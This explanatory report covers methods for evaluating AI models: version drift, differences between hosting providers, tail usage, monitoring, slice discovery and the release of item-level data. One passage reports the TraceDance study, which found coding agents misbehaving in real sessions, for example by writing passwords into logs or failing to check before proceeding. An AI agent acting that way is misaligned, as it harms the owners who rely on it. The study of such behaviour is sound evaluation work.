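A narrow test can also make a change look much larger than it is. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. One test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described GPT-4's result as a complete reversal in apparent accuracy.

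Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. They tested the same models on 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. Its default answer had changed, but neither version could really test whether a number was prime.

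Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own. These are GPT-4's results, with the March figure for composites worked out from the other two:

| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Composites | about 70% | 99.8% |
| Average | 84.0% | 51.1% |

The March version did much better in the test by Chen and colleagues than in the one by Narayanan and Kapoor, which excluded composites with any factor below 30. Chen and colleagues did not exclude them, and about two thirds of the composites in their range are even or end in 5. Calling those numbers composite and all the others prime would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. The drop to 51% may therefore have happened almost entirely because GPT-4 stopped using this shortcut.

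The same two models can thus produce almost any result, depending on the mix of questions. If one model always answers "prime" and the other always answers "composite", their scores differ by 100 points on a test with only primes. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, both score 50%, and the average hides that they disagree on every question.

GPT-4 had also changed on a task without this flaw, in which Chen and colleagues asked it how many "happy numbers" a short range contained. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) Accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%. The June version mostly did not follow the instruction to work step by step, and its average answer shrank from over 2,100 characters to ten. Without that instruction, the June version did no worse than the earlier one, scoring 32% compared with 27%.

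This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability, which comes mostly from pretraining, and behaviour, which later training can change quickly. They make a similar point about the programming test, which counted an answer as a failure if it had extra text around the code, without checking whether the code was correct. But they accept that a change in behaviour can harm users as much as a lost capability, because a product that depends on a particular prompt may stop working. Scientific American reported that OpenAI acknowledged at the time that performance on some tasks might have got worse, although most of its metrics had improved.

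### The same model on different servers

A model's answers can also differ between companies that run it at the same time. Anyone can download an open model, and many hosting providers sell access to one. Epoch AI tested several open models, including GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, through different providers. It used GPQA-Diamond, a science test with 198 questions, and averaged four runs. Scores differed between providers for every model, by varying amounts. Epoch AI concluded that the provider is the largest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for open models.

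The causes were mostly faults in the service. Some providers cut answers short or returned empty ones, and some set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. Amazon's service never received the setting for how much the model should reason, so the model scored the same at all three levels. Providers also had more trouble with the recently released GLM-4.6 than with an established model such as Qwen3. A buyer who chooses a new model by its published score may therefore get noticeably worse results from a cheaper host.

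The size of the gaps depends partly on how Epoch AI scored errors. If a request still failed after three retries, Epoch AI counted it as a wrong answer. A model with 80% accuracy would therefore score 72% if 10% of its requests failed, even though 80% of the answers it gave were correct. This is a fair measure for a customer who needs an answer immediately, but it overstates the loss for one who can try again later. Small gaps may also be noise, since a test with 198 questions can't reliably detect small differences.

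### Average use and the heaviest users

Averages can hide differences in how quickly models use up customers' subscription allowances, as well as differences in quality. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that before launching GPT-5.6 Sol, the team had focused on average and median usage and missed cases where the heaviest usage was much higher, as Xu and Wu report. After the launch, some customers complained that Sol's highest reasoning setting used up their allowance much faster than GPT-5.5 had, even though OpenAI's chief executive had said that GPT-5.6 was up to 54% more token-efficient than its predecessor as a coding agent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*.

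The median does not measure how much the heaviest users consume. If the top 5% of users double their use, the median stays the same. The mean changes, but not by much if those users account for a small part of the total or if others use less.

Xu and Wu's data show this on a small scale. On the instruction-following benchmark IFBench, the median number of tokens per request rose by 13%, from 992 with GPT-5.5 to 1,118 with Sol. The 95th percentile, which only one request in 20 exceeds, rose by 68%, from 3,339 to 5,613. Across their three benchmarks, the mean rose by only about 6%, because Sol used fewer tokens on the knowledge questions.

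Some customers may have seen a much larger increase. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach compared two 14-day periods of very heavy use at the same high reasoning setting. The number of sessions was nearly the same, but tokens per session rose from 7.3 million with GPT-5.5 to 16.45 million with Sol. These are one person's records, and the work may have differed between the two periods.

### Monitoring over time

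To notice a decline, a company needs to rerun a fixed set of test items on a schedule, using the same settings and servers as its customers' requests. If it also runs them on a frozen copy of the model and software, it can tell a change in the service from a fault in the test. The items should include cases with opposite correct answers, so that a model that has started to favor one answer by default doesn't appear to have improved.

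Such a test detects large declines sooner than small ones. If two runs of an unchanged service disagree on a fifth of 200 items, comparing one day with another reliably detects only drops of about 9 points or more. Comparing one week with the next detects drops of about 3.3 points, but averaging over a week dilutes a severe fault that lasts a single day. A daily comparison at the usual 5% significance threshold produces about 18 false alarms a year, so the company needs a stricter threshold or a second test to confirm each alarm.

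The company also has to divide its traffic into segments, such as server type, product, model version and session age, because a fault can be concentrated in one segment. For example, GPT-5.5 had a harmless fault in which it mentioned goblins unusually often. WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, relays figures from an April 2026 OpenAI report, in which ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of traffic but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions was about 78 times that of the rest of the traffic, which points an investigator to the training for that personality.

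Published figures seldom include such a breakdown. OpenAI reports service availability as an aggregate across subscription levels, models and error types, and acknowledges in *Increase in users hitting Codex rate limits* that individual customers' experience may differ.

Within each segment, evaluators should report tail statistics alongside the average, such as the 95th and 99th percentiles of cost and delay, the worst hour, and the share of users who had several failures in a row. These take more data to estimate than an average does, since the 95th percentile of 100 requests depends on about five of them.

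User reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, as they did in both of Anthropic's cases. But they are hard to interpret, because people also complain when nothing has changed. In 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that people may simply notice more of a model's limits as they use it more. Reports are most useful when they include the time, the product and an example that an engineer can rerun. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the faults of spring 2026 because users sent in feedback or posted reproducible examples online.

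## Methods for finding differences nobody specified in advance

Monitoring by server, product or model version reveals a fault only if the fault is more common in some of them than in others. Benchmarks have the same limitation, because evaluators usually break scores down by topics or groups chosen beforehand. Several methods instead search for groups where performance differs. They can reveal weaknesses that nobody had thought of, but also patterns that are due to chance.

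### Slice discovery

Slice discovery methods take a trained model and test examples with known answers, and look for groups of similar examples that the model often gets wrong. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced an influential three-step method for images and medical recordings.

1. Embed. A second model, trained on examples paired with text, converts each example into a list of numbers, so that similar examples get similar numbers.
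2. Slice. A clustering algorithm groups examples that have similar numbers, correct answers and predictions, so errors of the same kind tend to end up together.
3. Describe. The second model converts text into numbers on the same scale, so the method can look for the phrase that lies closest to each group.

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's weaknesses, so Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known ones. In each, they made one kind of example rare in the training data, gave it wrong labels, or let the model rely on a misleading clue. Their method, Domino, found 36% of the affected groups of examples, or slices, which was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It gave the slice's exact name in 35% of cases.

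A person also has to interpret the groups. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students slices from an object-detection model. The students described where they thought the model failed, such as on "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then collected photographs matching each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than on the object in general. By this standard, 73% of descriptions based on Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for a rival method and 35% for random collections of errors.

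A slice that looked convincing was no more likely to lead to a correct description. When at least 15 of the 20 images in a slice fitted the student's description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, about the same as the overall rate of 61% for the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the methods select for errors. A slice may show a dozen pizza photographs that the model got wrong and leave out the many that it got right. The three students who saw the same slice all gave the same description only 25% of the time.

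Newer methods are designed to make the groups easier to interpret. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a network that first predicts concepts people can understand, such as "has wings", and then classifies the image from those concepts. It can therefore separate errors in which the network got a concept wrong from errors in which the concepts were right but their combination was rare. The drawback is that this extra network has to be trained. For language models, *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reduced the human work needed to find groups of errors in detecting toxic comments. Its algorithm selects which errors a person should check, and it did well on several groups with 2% to 10% of the available labels.

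### Searching on one half and testing on the other

The main safeguard against patterns produced by chance is to search for slices in one half of the data and test the best candidate on the other half. Suppose two equally good models take a test with 20 slices of 100 items each and disagree on a fifth of the items. In the search half, with 50 items per slice, the largest gap due to chance will again typically be about 14 points. The expected gap on the same slice in the other half is zero.

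Suppose one slice has a true gap of 10 points, and the analyst follows up only measured gaps of at least 14. This slice's measured gap will reach 14 points about 30% of the time. When it does, the gap in the search half will average about 17 points, because chance must add at least 4 points to the true gap for it to reach the cutoff.

| Slice that the analyst follows up | Gap in the search half | Average gap in the test half |
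|---|---|---|
| No true difference | about 14 points | 0 points |
| True difference of 10 points | about 17 points | 10 points |

The test half gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate of the gap, because the margin of error with 50 items is about 12 points. If the analyst accepts any slice whose gap is at least 10 points in the same direction, about 8% of the false slices will pass and about 44% of the true ones will fail. The analyst can use the test half only once, because choosing a new slice after seeing the result turns that half into a second search half.

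*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) shows the same shrinkage in real data. Its procedure, JANUS, starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares one model's error rates with and without each property. It shuffles the labels to see how large a gap chance can produce, then checks the properties that pass this test on held-out questions.

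One analysis examined 34 properties of questions from LongBench v2, a test about long documents. Only one property stood out from the shuffled versions. Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate was 36 points lower on questions with many names and similar phrases than on the rest, but on held-out questions the gap was only 5 points. The 36-point gap had a p-value of 0.008 on its own and 0.28 after false-discovery control for all 34 properties.

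Large real differences survive this check. Repantis and colleagues also wrote 160 questions about linked tables. Some questions required three lookups to find a code, while the others required one. The error rate was 65% on the three-lookup questions and 7.5% on the others. Six of the ten properties they tried passed both checks. In a slightly different version of the analysis, the average gap for those six fell from 46 points to 34. Five of the six were variations on the longer chain of lookups, so the six were not separate findings.

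However, small samples make the check insensitive. In simulations with the same sample sizes, JANUS confirmed true differences of 5 to 15 points less than 10% of the time. Differences had to reach about 36 to 47 points before JANUS confirmed them 80% of the time. It also reported more false patterns than standard false-discovery control. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the LongBench errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS confirmed at least one pattern 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the standard method with the same held-out check.

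### Skills taken from written solutions

A subject label such as "chemistry" does not show which skills a question requires. To find those skills, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, had GPT-4o solve about 46,000 questions from 12 benchmarks, most of which combined text and images. GPT-4o worked step by step and named the skill behind each step at several levels of detail, such as "visual recognition" and "treble clef recognition". Grouping the questions by skill produced 278 slices with at least 100 questions each.

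GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4 points of one another. But Gemini was 18 points more accurate than the average of the other two at computing molar mass, and 19 points less accurate at applying constitutional law. The same method can compare successive versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly 50 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus on many legal skills.

The reported gaps are probably somewhat too large, because they are the largest of several hundred, but luck is unlikely to explain them entirely. If the three models were equally good and any two disagreed on a fifth of the questions, the largest gap among 278 independent slices of 100 questions would be about 12 points. Many of the real slices overlap or contain more questions, which lowers that figure.

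The researchers also tested whether the results held for other questions. They sent each question to the model that had scored best on the relevant skills across the other questions. This raised accuracy by about 3 points across the 12 benchmarks, and by 3.5 to 6.8 points on MMLU-Pro, depending on which single model they compared this method with. Gaps due to chance would not have raised accuracy. But sending all law questions to one model and all chemistry questions to another might have produced some of the same gain, so the test doesn't show that skills are better labels than subjects.

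To check GPT-4o's skill labels, Moayeri and colleagues mixed them with unrelated skills and asked three other models which ones were relevant. These models accepted 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels. In a smaller check, people accepted 95.7%. The labels were about as relevant when GPT-4o got the question wrong as when it got it right. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o misread a musical note but correctly listed reading notes as a skill.

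### Differences described in words

Two models can both be right and still write very different answers. VibeCheck (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares two models' answers to the same prompts and describes in words how they differ.

1. GPT-4o reads a small sample of paired answers and proposes traits on which they differ, such as formal or friendly.
2. Two other language models judge which answer in each pair has more of each trait. They see every pair in both orders, because judges often favour an answer for its position.
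3. The program drops traits on which the judges rarely agree or the models barely differ.
4. It uses the remaining traits to guess which model wrote each answer, then asks for new traits that would explain the wrong guesses.

Dunlap and colleagues applied VibeCheck to conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. Llama 3 70B was about as popular there as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, although it scored lower on traditional benchmarks. VibeCheck described Llama's answers as friendlier and funnier, with more formatting and fewer comments on ethics. On held-out conversations, the traits it found identified the model 80% of the time and the user's preferred answer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A generic list of ten traits identified the model less often (72%) but predicted preferences about equally well, so the extra differences VibeCheck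 found had little bearing on which answers users preferred.

The method was even better at telling GPT-4o from Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics problems that both had solved, where an accuracy score could not show any difference between them. It identified the model 97% of the time, partly because Llama put its steps under headings.

VibeCheck can miss serious differences. Dunlap and colleagues compared its findings with those of 200 people who had studied answers by ChatGPT and by humans. VibeCheck found most of the same differences but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts. Its judge models also make mistakes, and a second run can produce different traits.

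### Tests built from real agent sessions

An agent can finish its task and still do something its owner would object to, such as writing a password into a log. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such behaviour in 252,557 sessions of the agent programs Claude Code and OpenClaw, and turned the cases it found into tests.

1. A language model reads 20,000 sessions that the researchers have set aside and lists possible misbehaviour. The researchers review the list and keep recurring kinds. (Users can also describe a behaviour of their own.)
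2. A program scans the remaining sessions for signs of each behaviour, and a cheap language model checks the candidates.
3. The system cuts each confirmed session just before the bad decision.
4. The models under test each write the next turn. Three judge models grade it from 0 to 5, and it passes if the average is at least 4.

This produced 107 benchmarks with 4,125 cases. Nine leading models passed 26.7% of the cases on average, but the rate varied widely by behaviour. It was 67.9% when the model only had to write a valid command for a tool, and 8.1% when it had to check something before continuing. The overall ranking also hid some reversals. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 33.5%, about 10 points ahead of Kimi K3, but when an error message stated the fix, Kimi K3 applied it properly in 57.8% of cases and Opus in 27.8%.

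Two people reviewed 100 cases, and both confirmed the misbehaviour in 84 of them. On those 84, the judge models agreed with the human pass-or-fail grades 81% of the time, about as often as the two people agreed with each other.

The pass rates do not measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because every case comes from a session in which an agent had already gone wrong. A response can also fail without showing the misbehaviour being tested for. Opus 4.8 passed more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (33.5% compared with 27.2%), but a smaller share of Sol's failures showed that misbehaviour. Multiplying each model's failure rate by this share shows that about 22% of all responses from both models contained it, so a buyer who cared only about avoiding it would have no reason to prefer Opus.

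### Comparing what happens inside models

All the methods for language models described so far compare answers, but with open models, researchers can also compare internal activity. Much of this work uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a list of many thousands. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it, usually with help from a language model.

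Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, used these features to break down benchmark scores. For a feature c, the model's score on one benchmark is

score(c) = Σ m_i × s_i / Σ s_i

where m_i is the model's result on item i and s_i is how strongly the item activates the feature. If a feature has a strength of 0.8 on an item that the model fails and 0.2 on one that it passes, the score is 0.2. The method then averages over benchmarks. It also adds up each feature's activity to show which concepts the benchmarks hardly test.

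On ten benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B did well on features related to coding and offering help, and badly on those related to politely refusing inappropriate requests. The benchmarks never activated 314 features, including some about explaining the limits of what an assistant can do. In SWE-bench, a software engineering test, compilers and computer security were among the least covered concepts, which is easy to verify because none of the 12 projects behind the test belongs to either field.

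The findings about ability are less certain. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may mean only that a feature is active on hard questions. The weak features included one for the addition operator, perhaps because plus signs appear in difficult mathematics problems. Item response theory could help separate difficulty from ability. The researchers also repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random 20% of the questions each time, and the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.014. But the repeats shared most of their questions, so the error from the choice of questions is about twice as large.

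An autoencoder built for one model can help analyse another. When Bohacek and colleagues studied Llama with an autoencoder from the smaller Gemma 2, they found similar themes, although the individual features did not match one to one. Crosscoder model diffing trains one autoencoder on the activity of two models at the same time, such as a model before and after post-training. A feature that is strong in only one of them may reflect a difference between the models, but it needs checking because the training rule that keeps most features inactive can make a shared feature appear to belong to only one model.

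Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, use three summary measures instead of thousands of features. They process 100 ordinary prompts and record the model's lowest average uncertainty about the next token, along with two measures of how widely its internal activity spreads. One of these is the participation ratio,

PR = (Σ λ_k)² / (K × Σ λ_k²)

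where λ_k is the amount of variation along direction k, out of K directions. With four directions, the ratio is 1 if the variation is spread equally and 0.25 if it all lies along one of them. Qwen 3B and Mistral 7B got similar scores on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but Mistral's activity was spread more widely.

It is much less clear whether these measures predict behaviour. Among eight models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, those with lower uncertainty were more accurate on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with a rank correlation of −0.80. But larger models also tend to be less uncertain, and after the researchers accounted for size, the correlation was only −0.29, which is not significant with eight models. The measures also correlated with results on two tests that the researchers designed for the purpose. For one, the correlation ranged from −0.44 to −0.87 depending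 on the lengths of text they used to measure uncertainty.

Stronger evidence would come from changing the internal activity. If weakening a feature removes a behaviour, and weakening other features by the same amount does not, the feature probably helps cause that behaviour. POLCA, which groups examples by how their loss changes in different directions during training, needs similar tests to show that its groups correspond to skills. Without such tests, an internal difference is mainly useful for deciding what to test in the model's answers.

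### Unreliable labels, trivial findings and missing ground truth

Many of these methods rely on labels written by a language model, and the effect of a wrong label depends on why it is wrong. Random mistakes make a real gap look smaller. If a model errs on 40% of the questions in a slice and 10% of all others, but a fifth of the questions labelled as part of the slice don't belong there, the slice's measured error rate is 34%. But if the labeller can see which questions the model failed, it may produce a category that fits those failures, making a gap appear where none exists. Repantis and colleagues therefore require analysts to fix the definitions before looking at errors in the data they will use. A second model can check the labels, but it may make the same mistakes as the first, so people should also check a sample.

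A slice can also be real but useless. A search for high error rates will tend to return the hardest questions, which most models fail. Someone comparing two models should therefore search for slices where the models' scores differ, rather than slices where one model scores badly. Even then, the clearest difference may be a habit such as writing headings. An analyst can ignore findings that would not change which model someone chooses or how they use it.

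Researchers can count how many planted flaws a method finds, but natural flaws may be harder to find, and nobody knows how many a real model has. Natural flaws are also difficult to count. *GH-ESD* (2025), which presents a method for finding errors on individual objects in images, points out that one discovered slice may cover two true ones, or two discovered slices may be halves of one. Researchers can instead write new questions that fit a slice's description and give them to both models. If the gap appears again, the finding is useful even if the search missed other gaps.

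### Publishing results for every item

Outsiders can use most of these methods only if they have the results for each item. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which just 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their evaluation results, and they recommend publishing every system's result on every item, together with any labels the items have. Without these results, other researchers must either trust the totals or pay to rerun the tests, which gets more expensive as models and benchmarks grow. Burnell and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that was excellent at recognising ships and horses but relied on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the picture's source, which its overall accuracy did not reveal.

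*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* notes that developers of educational tests have long used item-level results to remove faulty questions and check what a test measures. It proposes a common format that records the original question, the exact prompt, the model's settings, its answer and the score. These details matter because changing the prompt can reverse which of two models scores higher.

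One objection is that published questions may end up in training data. A developer can avoid this by publishing each question's score under an item number and keeping the questions private. Outsiders could then calculate churn and paired standard errors, but they could not label the questions by skill or check the answer key. The position paper suggests keeping shared records of how often each item has been used and whether it has leaked. Developers could also release the questions when they retire a benchmark.

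Cost is a weaker objection. At one byte each, the scores for the more than 10.7 million responses in the paper's archive would take up only about 11 megabytes. The text of the questions and answers takes far more space, but most of the work is in cleaning, documenting and maintaining the data. Burnell and colleagues note that researchers have had little incentive to do this, and that many fear others will find flaws in their systems or publish further results first. They suggest that journals and funders could require researchers to release the data, and that those who do should get credit when others use it.

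Privacy is harder to protect when the test items come from real users. Min and colleagues removed identifying details from their agent sessions but did not release the sessions, so outsiders cannot rebuild the benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues accept that some results must stay private, but point out that psychology and medicine have made progress on sharing sensitive data. A company that cannot share its records could let an outside auditor choose the slices from half of them and run the confirmation test on the other half.
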